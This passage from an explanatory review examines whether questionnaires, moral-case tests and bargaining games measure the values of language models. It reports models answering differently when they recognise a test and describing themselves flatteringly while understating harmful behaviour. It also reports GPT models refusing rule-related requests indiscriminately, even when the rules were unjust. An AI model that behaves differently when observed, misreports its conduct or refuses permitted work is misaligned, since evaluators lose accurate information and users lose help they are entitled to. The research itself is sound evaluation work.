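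Agreement bias can't explain this result. When the researchers reverse-worded every item, agreeing more would have made GPT-4 look worse, but it still looked better in the longer batches. The shift did fall by about half, to 0.54 standard deviations.

Newer models also describe themselves in flattering terms. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 on conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 for people, and 2.11 on neuroticism, compared with 3.04. Its extraversion score was close to the human average. In Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, which compared seven models with 70 people, the models also scored higher on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability.

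These scores could be accurate, since developers train assistants to be thorough and patient. To find out, a tester needs evidence from outside the questionnaire. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models understated their harmful behaviour when describing themselves, and that most of the understatement disappeared when they were asked about AI assistants in general.

Forced choices can reduce desirability bias. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, paired statements about different traits that were about equally desirable. They tested nine models playing personas with known traits. The bias was large on ordinary rating scales and much smaller with the matched pairs, which still recovered most of the personas' traits. Like a Q-sort, though, this format reveals little about the overall levels of traits.

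#### Changes in wording and language

If a model has a stable moral preference, trivial changes to the question shouldn't alter it. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of GPT models' preferences in moral dilemmas. This is a failure of parallel-forms reliability, as is the weak agreement between GPT-5.1's value rankings under different prompts.

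A 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* tested the effect of language on five systems: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat. Each completed a 60-item Big Five questionnaire 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and Le Chat also did so in French. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news report on the study, the language alone could considerably change the traits the answers suggested.

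Such a change has two possible explanations. The translation may have altered the intercepts or loadings, which would be a flaw in the test. Or the model may really behave differently in Chinese, much as Claude expressed more warmth in Hindi than in Russian. Questionnaire scores alone can't show which explanation is right. A tester would have to check whether the items work the same way in both languages, then look at the model's ordinary replies in each. Until then, a claim such as "this model is more agreeable than people" needs to specify the language.

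Loadings can differ as well as intercepts. In human data, the item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounts for 0.60² = 36% of the variation in answers. Sühr and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times and got a loading of 0.25, or about 6%. However, the human answers came from 470 different people, while GPT-4's came from repeated runs of one model, whose open-mindedness may hardly have varied. That could make the loading low even if the item measures the same trait in GPT-4 as in people.

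Invariance can hold for one pair of models and fail for another. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared four recent models with one another, each answering as particular people based on information about those people. When the models had the most information, loadings did not differ significantly between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, but they differed on 21 items between DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus.

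### Why consistent answers can mislead

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that approaches 1 when the items are strongly correlated across respondents. They usually consider 0.7 adequate. But alpha doesn't indicate why the items are correlated.

Suppose three models ignore the content of the items, and one always answers 4, another 3 and another 2. If all the items are worded in the same direction, every item ranks the models in the same order and alpha is 1. If the tester rewords half of the items to mean the opposite and flips their scores, the model that always answers 4 scores high on one half and low on the other, and the model that always answers 2 does the reverse. The two halves then rank the models in opposite orders, so alpha collapses even though the models answer as before.

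Meyer and colleagues found almost this pattern across 29 scales and tasks. On those with few or no reversed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists normally consider good or excellent. On balanced ones, the correlation between items fell to nearly zero and alpha turned negative. The share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with internal consistency in models and −0.41 in people. People's answers also lost some consistency on balanced scales, but kept much of it.

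A model's answers can have a high alpha and still fail other checks. In the 2023 study by Sühr and colleagues, Llama 2 had an average alpha of 0.94 on a questionnaire, but its answers fitted the expected structure very badly, with a fit index of 0.49. A model's alpha is therefore of little use without the proportion of reversed items and a check of the structure.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

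In the experiment by Salecha and colleagues, asking questions in batches probably changed the answers because it made the test easier to recognise. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey, its answers to single items shifted about as much as when it saw five items at once.

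In the measurement model, the intercept then depends on whether the respondent recognises the test. Even a perfectly consistent score may hold only under test conditions, whereas developers and users mostly want to know the AI model's values in ordinary use. Human baselines contain a similar error, because people also know when they are filling in a questionnaire, and some flatter themselves. But if recognition shifts a model's answers more or less than it shifts people's, the gap will look like a difference in values.

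Rewording the items doesn't solve the problem. Salecha and colleagues tried it and found a similar bias, so the models weren't just recalling the published wording. They suspect that the effect is strongest for famous questionnaires, which appear often in training data, and may be weaker for obscure or less judgemental ones. A tester could also scatter single questions among ordinary requests, or study real conversations, as Anthropic did to identify Claude's values. Games and staged scenarios don't avoid the problem by themselves, because a model may recognise those as tests too.

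### Is strict invariance too much to ask?

Some researchers, including the political scientist Christian Welzel, reject strict invariance as a requirement even for comparisons between people. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, uses Welzel's index of "emancipative values". Another researcher, Sokolov, found that the index isn't invariant across countries, apart from a component on pro-choice attitudes. If researchers use such an index to compare Sweden and Nigeria, it may seem unfair to require invariance when testing models.

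The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't rescue most comparisons between models and people. Meuleman and colleagues have replied that ignoring failures of invariance can distort conclusions about people too. The size of the failure also matters. An index that is slightly off may still rank countries sensibly if they are far apart, but in the models that Meyer and colleagues tested, bias accounted for most of the differences the questionnaire was supposed to measure. (They tested personality and attitudes to risk, so the proportion may be different for values.)

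### Validating the tests afresh

One reply is to keep the human questionnaires but test their validity again for models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes how a team led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind did this with 18 models. According to Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, the researchers gave the models two Big Five questionnaires and checked whether extraversion on one correlated strongly with extraversion on the other, and only weakly with the remaining traits. Cronbach and Meehl used the same kind of reasoning in their example of sweating palms.

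This is much better than assuming the test works, but the variation in scores came from prompts that gave the models different personalities. A model that follows an instruction to be outgoing will probably seem outgoing on both questionnaires. The correlation shows that the tests can detect a persona, which is useful for designing chatbot characters, but it doesn't show that the model has a stable trait without an assigned persona. The result also may not transfer to other models. Sühr and colleagues borrowed personas from an earlier version of this project and still did not find the five-trait structure in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

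In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) replaced the human constructs. He wrote 300 items about things that assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave each item to each of 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five clusters, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Alpha was at least 0.93 for each cluster, and about half of the items were reverse-worded. The same clusters appeared again when he split the data in two.

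Even so, when he measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the statements, and the scores barely correlated with people's ratings of the models' behaviour. Writing items specifically for models evidently doesn't make their answers valid. Such items are also less useful for studying human values, because a questionnaire about unwanted disclaimers has no natural human baseline.

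### Computational analogues

Lin proposes a middle way: defining a computational analogue that keeps the human construct's role in the theory but allows for a different mechanism. The item "I worry about the future", for example, presupposes a lasting self that experiences time and can come to harm, and nobody has established that language models have one. To test for an analogue of anxiety, a tester would drop such wording and identify what anxiety does. It might, for instance, make someone more cautious when there are signs of danger, and the tester can look for that caution in a model's output.

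*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) suggests why the wording matters. Across 50 models and 45 questionnaires, one dimension dominated the differences between models, and it was related to whether items referred to an inner life and how socially desirable they were. Two models might therefore get different scores on an empathy scale partly because one is more likely to describe itself as having feelings. The study also tried a prompt that told models to answer as themselves, using functional analogues of human experiences. But such a prompt leaves the model to choose the analogue, whereas Lin's proposal requires the researcher to define it and then validate the measure.

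A model's analogue of concern for fairness could be a tendency to let a division depend on how it treats the people involved. A tester could change how many orders Ana and Ben completed and see how the model changes their bonuses, without asking whether unfairness upsets it. Whether this captures enough of the human construct is a matter of judgement, and someone who thinks resentment is essential to caring about fairness will say it does not.

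An analogue doesn't give people and models a common scale either, but it makes a more modest comparison possible. If the same respondent answers two versions of a case, a constant intercept cancels when the tester subtracts one answer from the other:

(intercept + loading × level 1) − (intercept + loading × level 2) = loading × (level 1 − level 2)

If the loadings are positive in both people and models, the tester can then check whether a change shifts their responses in the same direction. To compare how strongly they respond, the tester still has to show that the loadings are equal. The tester also needs to vary the order and labels of the options, so that a preference for option B isn't mistaken for a response to the case.

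## Whether a model's stated values match its reasons and its actions

A model can state a value, act in line with it, or act because of it. Suppose a model says that it values honesty, and it points out a fatal flaw in a user's business plan, as an honest adviser would. If it reports a fatal flaw in every plan, including sound ones, then honesty doesn't explain its reply. A questionnaire covers only the values a model states. A tester has to give the model a task to learn whether it acts in line with the value, and then vary the quality of the plan to learn whether the value explains the action, as with the order counts in the bonus example.

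### How large a gap would set models apart from people

A gap between a model's stated values and its actions doesn't show that the model is unlike us, because people also fall short of the values they profess. Psychologists call this the value-action gap, and have studied it in recycling and other environmental behaviour.

The kind of gap between statements and actions matters more than its size. Suppose everyone recycles exactly half as much as they say people should. The shortfall is large, but the correlation between what people say and what they do is 1, so their statements still predict who recycles most. Now suppose that the people who praise recycling most recycle no more than anyone else. The average shortfall could be the same, but people's statements would not predict how much they recycle. A model whose statements did not predict its actions would differ from people more than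 one that only fell short of what it said, and a model whose statements predicted the opposite of its actions would differ still more.

The causes of the lapses matter too. Someone who skips recycling because the bin is far away is avoiding effort, which is easy to understand. It would be much stranger if their choice depended on whether the options were labeled with letters or numbers.

Comparing the average shortfalls of people and models requires measurement invariance. Correlations partly avoid this requirement, but they depend on how much the respondents differ from one another.

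Nunes and colleagues (2024), as summarised in MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about abstract moral principles and a set of concrete cases about the same principles, and compared the results with a human baseline. People's abstract answers accounted for only 17–38% of the variation in their judgements of the cases. For the models, the figure was 1–10%. With only two models, though, the variation in their judgements probably came from repeated runs, so there may have been little to explain. Both tests asked for opinions, so neither measured conduct.

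### Choosing between described actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared what models say about a value with the actions they choose. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to get 132 scenarios, such as work in India or religion in the United States. For each scenario and each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory, they had a language model write one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, 14,784 actions in all. Seven models then rated how much they agreed with each value and, in a separate task, chose between the two actions. The researchers averaged the answers over eight versions of each prompt.

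They describe the mismatch as substantial. The F1 score for agreement between statements and choices ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, the best model. The raw counts look much better, though. Statement and choice conflicted in 14% of the 7,392 combinations of value and scenario for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the other models in between.

Both sets of figures are correct. As in ValueCompass, the F1 score here depends on the values a model rejects, and models reject few. Suppose that a model rejects 20 out of 100 values in words and 20 in its choices, and that 12 of these are the same. Eight values are rejected only in words and eight only in choices, so there are 16 conflicts, and the model is consistent 84% of the time. But the F1 score is

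2 × 12 / (20 + 20) = 0.6

If the model had rejected 20 values at random each time, we would expect 32 conflicts. The 16% conflict rate is therefore well below chance, though still well short of perfect consistency.

The direction of the conflicts is more informative than their number. In 903 of Claude Sonnet 4's 1,106 conflicts, it endorsed a value and then chose the action that went against it, which at least resembles a person falling short of an ideal. GPT-3.5 Turbo did the reverse in 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts, rejecting a value and then choosing the action that expressed it. People are less often accused of this kind of hypocrisy, though they do sometimes behave better than their stated principles or pursue status while denying that they care about it.

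Some of the conflicts may not be real. One model rejected "social power" in the Indian workplace but chose an action that began "I make decisions for my team, delegate tasks effectively", which many people would call management. In another case, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, which a loyal member might well do. When 27 people with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of 90 actions, they judged 88% to be correct. The 12% error rate could account for a good part of the 14–19% conflict rate.

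The models also only chose between descriptions, and their choices had no consequences. Bargaining games and ordinary work tasks come closer to testing how a model acts.

### Comparing test scores with ordinary work

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three established psychological tests and paired each with a realistic task:

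- **Sexism.** The models wrote reference letters for 48 imaginary candidates, half of them women. The researchers counted stereotypically male words, such as "confident", and stereotypically female ones, such as "warm".
- **Racism.** The models recommended neighbourhoods in ten US cities to users who described themselves as white or Black. The researchers compared the neighbourhoods' income, rent, unemployment and other indicators of prosperity.
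- **Morality.** The models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, each linked to one of the five moral foundations, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld that foundation.

The tests correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. But the scores were poor predictors of behaviour, as their correlations with the tasks were weakly positive or negative across all three tests. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that seemed less prejudiced on the tests tended to show more bias in the tasks.

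Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. That is plausible, but the racism result may also have another cause. Larger models within a family tended to get better scores on the racism test and yet give white and Black users more unequal advice. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the difference in neighbourhood prosperity rose steadily from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest. A model can steer Black users to poorer areas only if it has learned which areas are poor, and larger models have learned more. They are probably also better at choosing questionnaire answers that sound acceptable. Greater learning could therefore produce the negative correlation, although the advice would still be just as unequal.

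A more basic flaw in the sexism measure is that its list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter that praises "her work" therefore counts as more feminine than an otherwise identical letter that praises "his work". This raises every model's score and means that differences between models partly reflect how often they use pronouns.

Jung and colleagues cite research in which people with higher hostile sexism scores gave female candidates for management jobs worse evaluations. They didn't have people do the same tasks as the models, so we can't compare the size of the gap between stated values and actions in people and models. The correlations are also imprecise because this part of the analysis included only 16 models. Still, ordinary human failings would weaken the link between what people say and what they do rather than reverse it, so the racism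 result, if it holds up, is real evidence that models differ from people.

Contreras wrote a questionnaire specifically for models and compared their answers with their behaviour. He gave 25 models 20 everyday prompts, five times each, and had 151 people rate 300 of the 2,500 replies. The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with these ratings. This result rules out, or at least weakens, the explanation that models' self-descriptions don't match their behaviour because human questionnaires cover the wrong topics.

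Could the ratings have been too noisy to reveal a connection? Random error in a measure limits how strongly it can correlate with anything else, roughly according to this formula:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Contreras estimated that the human ratings had reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, so their correlation with the models' self-descriptions could be at most 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. The ratings were most reliable for guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests, but their correlation with the self-descriptions on that trait was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Three AI judges also rated the replies, and their ratings correlated with people's at 0.51, which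 suggests that the models differed in ways observers could see.

Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40, but with 25 models that figure cannot be reliably distinguished from zero. Models that called themselves verbose also wrote hardly more words than the others (0.12).

The human percentages from Nunes and colleagues correspond to correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6, though the comparison is loose. Their test is easier than one based on ordinary behaviour, because giving an opinion on a case is more like filling in a questionnaire. Even so, the difference between people and models seems too large to defend models' self-descriptions by saying that people are inconsistent too.

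Using another AI model to check models' self-descriptions might not help. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to users and engaging with their requests, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant, but a developer who relied only on AI judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

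### The facsimile problem

If questionnaire scores don't predict what a model will do, its explanations might, but only if the reasons it gives determine its answers.

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, published a proposal in *Nature* for testing whether models have moral competence, which requires appropriate reasons, or only moral performance. The facsimile problem makes this hard to test, because models are trained on many discussions of famous dilemmas and may reproduce the usual verdict and reasons from memory.

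Haas and colleagues want evidence from two kinds of tests. Adversarial tests use new cases in which the familiar answer would be wrong, to reveal whether a model is imitating. Confirmatory tests check whether the model's answers depend on the right facts, which would be positive evidence of competence.

UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches, mentions an adversarial case in which artificial insemination makes a father his child's half-brother. This could happen if a man can't have children and doctors use sperm donated by his own father to help his wife conceive. The husband would then be the child's legal father and biological half-brother.

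No relatives have had sex in this case, and the egg and sperm came from two people who aren't related by blood, so the usual concerns about abuse and inbreeding don't apply, even though the description sounds like incest. Other concerns remain, such as whether the husband felt pressured and what the couple will tell the child. A model that gives the stock answer and condemns the arrangement as incest has probably matched the wording to a familiar taboo. If it instead explains why the taboo doesn't apply and raises the other concerns, that is some evidence of competence.

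Avoiding the trap is only some evidence, because a model that approves of everything would also avoid it, so confirmatory tests are needed. The tester could add that the grandfather threatened to disinherit his son unless he agreed, which should make the model object. Moving the procedure from Monday to Tuesday should not change the model's answer. May gives a simpler example, in which lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but generally acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week is irrelevant.

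The tester also has to vary the answer format. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they replied briefly in their own words or picked from a list.

These tests become less useful once they are published, since later models may learn the answers. A model could also pass every test that Haas and colleagues propose without caring about anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some people reserve the term "moral competence" for agents that are responsible for their actions and care about others, and holds that current models don't meet this standard. The weaker kind of competence that these tests measure is still valuable to someone deciding whether to let a model allocate bonuses or transplants, because it makes the model's behaviour in new cases easier to predict.

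### Picking out the facts that matter

A model can't respond to the right facts unless it notices them, and most tests make them easy to notice. If a case says that a manager "betrayed" an employee, the writer has already told the model what matters. In a real email thread, the betrayal might be a single line among messages about lunch and parking. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all of the 69 papers in their survey used cases with the moral features already highlighted, and that only one gave models raw information to sort through.

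*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps. In the first experiment, six models and members of the public analysed 12 published cases. Another 590 people compared the analyses in pairs and chose the better one from each pair. Four of the models did better than the public at identifying the morally relevant facts, and no model did worse than the public on any of the five skills tested.

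In the second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished cases, removed morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at picking out what mattered. The published estimates imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's analysis would beat the human one about 41% of the time, down from 53% in the first experiment.

That is a modest drop, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage. The researchers chose the best of several human answers for each case but used each model's first answer. The two experiments also used different cases, so the models may have done better in the first one partly because those cases were in their training data. Professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment, which suggests either that philosophical training didn't help or that the raters couldn't recognise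 when it did.

More recent models seem to have overcome the problem. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on both studies, describes a much larger follow-up. His team had models list the relevant facts in 1,000 new cases, then added distracting details or an unrelated chat transcript. The lists stayed much the same, but the distractions badly affected a very small model's performance. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy to separate good models from one another. The cases were also all written descriptions, and anyone who turns a real situation into a few paragraphs has already left out most of what doesn't matter.

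Models can evidently recognize which outcome is better without always choosing accordingly. In another experiment that Lazar describes, the researchers took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, with every version clearly better than the one before. A series might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. Models put the versions in the right order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had them choose between each version and various unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one against the same rival, but the best models scored only 70–80% on this test of coherence. (A model without post-training scored 10%.) Chance probably explains some of the failures, since 20 choices give only a rough estimate of how often a statement wins.

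Lazar's team asked models for help getting around rules. Some of the rules were reasonable, while others were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to do so. That difference should affect whether a model helps, but the GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. Grok was just as indiscriminate but leaned toward helping, even with many harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the cases better. A GPT model that refused to help someone break a good rule might have correctly explained why the rule was good. But it would probably have refused even if the rule had been bad, so that explanation wouldn't have been the cause of the refusal.

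### Whether people's reasons are any better

People also give reasons that had little to do with their choices. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. If we don't conclude from this that people lack values, it seems unfair to conclude that a model lacks them because its explanations are also made up afterwards.

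The reasons models give appear to depend on whether they give them before or after answering. According to MINT Lab, Samway and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who lives and who dies. The models appealed more to duties and rules when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. At least one of these accounts must be incomplete, but a person who decides on principle and later defends the decision by its results could easily give an incomplete account too.

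So the reply answers the objection that invented reasons make a model unlike us, but it doesn't make those reasons reliable. People also have other ways of keeping one another consistent. Lazar points to institutions that hold people accountable and to informal social pressure. If a manager tells Ana that bonuses depend on output, and next month Ben gets the larger bonus for finishing fewer orders, Ana will complain. A model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones may face no such complaint, and Lazar notes that current models can easily produce a justification for either side of a question.

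Researchers could change the order counts to test a human manager's stated reason as well as a model's. If a single decision stayed the same, the stated reason could still be true, because Ana might deserve the money on other grounds too. Over many cases, the share of decisions that change would show how reliable the explanations are, and the human results would show how much reliability we can reasonably expect from a model.

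## Fairness norms, tested with bargaining games

In a bargaining game, a respondent divides money instead of giving an opinion about how to divide it. Economists have had people play such games for more than forty years, so the human baseline is large. They also have a mathematical theory of fair-minded play, which never predicts that a player will want to give away more than half. Several language models do exactly that. (No money changes hands when a model plays, so its choices carry less weight than a real payment through the payroll software would.)

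### Fairness as a social norm

According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people follow a social norm only if they believe that most others in their group follow it and that others think they should too. Someone who queues for a bus, but would push ahead if everyone else did, is following a norm.

Economists measure norms by asking people how appropriate an action is rather than whether they would do it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports such ratings for sharing money with someone who has no say in the amount. The estimated rating rose from −0.75 for giving nothing to 0.78 for giving five units, an equal split. It then fell to 0.37 for giving seven, so people were not simply rating generosity.

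Altruism, by contrast, is concern for another person's welfare, so an altruist might give a much poorer stranger everything rather than half. A strategic player is generous out of self-interest, like a shopkeeper who gives correct change only to keep customers. Fairness also has a statistical meaning in computer science, where it describes how an algorithm treats groups. For example, a lending algorithm might count as fair if it approves the same proportion of creditworthy men and women. The test that compared neighbourhood recommendations for white and Black users measured something of this kind, and a model that splits every $10 equally could still fail it.

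### The two games and how people play them

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed amounts. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who only wants money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. Game theorists call this reasoning, from the last move back to the first, backward induction.

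In the dictator game, the responder can't refuse the offer. A self-interested dictator gives nothing, and fear of refusal can't explain any generosity. Comparing this game with the ultimatum game, where the responder can refuse, helps to separate strategy from other motives for giving.

People don't play as self-interest predicts. Ultimatum offers average slightly more than 40%, and half is the most common offer, according to the meta-analyses that Araujo and Uhlig (2026) cite in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* Responders refuse about 16% of offers, and often refuse those below 20%, although refusing costs them money. In dictator games, people give about 28% on average. The difference suggests that some, but not most, of the generosity in ultimatum games is strategic.

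Players in these games usually divide money that neither of them earned. An equal split is an obvious choice then, so we learn little from it about how someone would divide Ana and Ben's bonus, where one worker finished more orders than the other. It's also uncertain how well the games predict behaviour elsewhere. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) notes that some studies find a modest correlation between giving in dictator games and real-life helpfulness, while others find none.

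#### Differences between societies

The 40% average comes largely from industrialised societies. In 2001 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues reported that average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family to make a living.

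Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some proposers offered more than half, and responders often rejected these offers. The researchers linked this to a local custom in which accepting a large gift puts the receiver under an obligation. A model given a two-sentence description of the game has no reason to assume such a custom.

### A formula for disliking inequality

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people care about their own money but also dislike unequal outcomes, which economists call inequity aversion. If player *i* receives *xᵢ* and player *j* receives *xⱼ*, then *i*'s utility, the value that *i* places on the outcome, is

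*Uᵢ* = *xᵢ* − α(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*) if *i* has less

*Uᵢ* = *xᵢ* − β(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*) if *i* has the same or more

The first parameter, α, which economists often call envy, measures how much *i* dislikes having less than the other player. The second, β, often called guilt, measures how much *i* dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is below 1 and that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α).

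The formula gives the smallest share that a responder will accept. Let the total be 1 and the offer be *s*, which is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − *s*, so the gap between them is 1 − 2*s*. Refusing leaves both with nothing and has a utility of 0. The responder therefore accepts if

*s* − α(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0

*s*(1 + 2α) ≥ α

*s* ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

If α is 0.5, the smallest acceptable share is 0.5 / 2, or 25%. If α is 1, it is 1 / 3, or about 33%. However large α becomes, this share stays below 50%, so this responder never refuses an equal split.

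Up to an equal split, each dollar the proposer gives away leaves them a dollar poorer but narrows the gap by two, which relieves 2β of guilt. Guilt alone makes giving worthwhile only if β is above 0.5, and then the proposer gives exactly half. Past half, each extra dollar given away also puts the proposer two dollars further behind, for a total loss of 1 + 2α. With $100 to divide and an α of 0.5, an equal split is worth 50 to the proposer, while giving away $60 is worth only 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 30.

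Fear of refusal doesn't change this, because the responder in the theory always accepts half. Inequity aversion therefore never makes a proposer prefer to give more than half in either game. The theory is a simplification. It predicts that dictators will give either nothing or half (unless β is exactly 0.5), but many real dictators give something in between.

### How six models divided the money

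Araujo and Uhlig had six models play both roles in the ultimatum game, with $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 at stake. In some prompts the model played for itself, and in others it advised a person. The other player was either a person or another AI model. The researchers ran each combination 50 times, starting afresh each time, and discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers. These are the averages over all stakes and players:

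| Model | Share offered | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig distinguish three patterns in these choices. In "Spock mode", a model keeps nearly everything for itself and accepts nearly any offer. In "human mode", it makes offers similar to people's and rejects low ones. In "altruistic mode", it gives away considerably more than half. The same model can switch between modes when the stake or the players change.

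With $10 at stake and another AI as the responder, the larger Llama model gave away about 92% when playing for itself and advised people to offer only about 20%. Both are unusual for people, but to a tester who looked only at its average of 44.1%, the model would have seemed the most human of the six.

One possible reason is that the model treats a user's money as worth protecting and its own as worthless, which would be reasonable, since a language model has nothing to buy. But the prompt also called the question "an economic problem" when a person asked for advice, but not when the model played for itself. That phrase might have led the model to a textbook solution, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from changing who got the money.

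Each tenfold increase in the stake lowered the average offer by about 13 percentage points for the smaller Llama, 9 for the larger one, and 5 for DeepSeek and Mistral, but raised Gemma's by about 6 and left GPT-5 mini's unchanged. Most of the models offered more to a person than to another AI (27 points more in DeepSeek's case), but Gemma offered people 24 points less. Together, the stake and the players' identities accounted for 84–94% of the variation in offers for four of the models, so those models were reasonably predictable even though they weren't consistently fair.

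As responders, most of the models accepted low offers. Solving the formula for α gives *s* / (1 − 2*s*), so Gemma's average threshold implies an α of about 0.15 and DeepSeek's implies about 0.25. Mistral's would require an α of about 7, a level of envy at which a person would reject an offer of $46 out of $100.

Keeping nearly everything was not always profitable either. Araujo and Uhlig estimated the payoff from each offer by assuming that people refuse less than 25%, the threshold for an α of 0.5. When GPT-5 mini advised a person who was bargaining with another person, its advice followed backward induction correctly, but under this assumption it would have lost about 92% of the attainable money because the other person would usually refuse.

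### What an offer above half means

An offer above half is not selfish, but it isn't fair by Fehr and Schmidt's formula either, because it replaces one inequality with another. Araujo and Uhlig initially suggested that training on human feedback had made some models too accommodating. They also read the models' stated reasons. In many of these, refusal was the main danger and a generous offer was the way to prevent it. Fairness often appeared only as a way of getting the offer accepted. Mistral's advice to a person, for example, was to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI. In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the seemingly altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk", and call the models' reasoning puzzling to a human observer.

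Offering 90% is puzzling because fear of refusal could justify it only if the proposer held very odd beliefs. A proposer who gives away 90% of $10 keeps $1, compared with $5 from an equal split. For the two offers to earn the same on average, responders would have to be five times as likely to accept the generous one. The proposer would therefore have to expect at least 80% of responders to refuse an equal split, which people hardly ever do.

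The larger Llama's behaviour also counts against this explanation. As a responder, it accepted 10% on average, so its offers weren't based on an expectation that others would be as demanding as itself. The risk of refusal is also the same whether the model plays for itself or advises someone, yet its offers were very different in the two cases.

The dictator game provides a cleaner test because the recipient can't refuse the offer. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave it to eight models with ten neutral wordings of the instructions. The most common choice was an equal split, which is more generous than the human average, but Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B frequently gave away most of the money. This shows that models can give away more than half even when refusal is impossible. Araujo and Uhlig tested different models, though, so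 the result doesn't rule out the possibility that Mistral made generous offers to avoid refusal.

Some of this giving may not reflect a stable motive such as altruism or caution, because it changed with the wording of the prompt. Gemini was far more generous when the prompt called the money "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". It also gave away a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Replacing the usual short system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model) with a longer one from DeepSeek's or Grok's chatbot also made several models more generous.

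### Telling fairness from strategy in models

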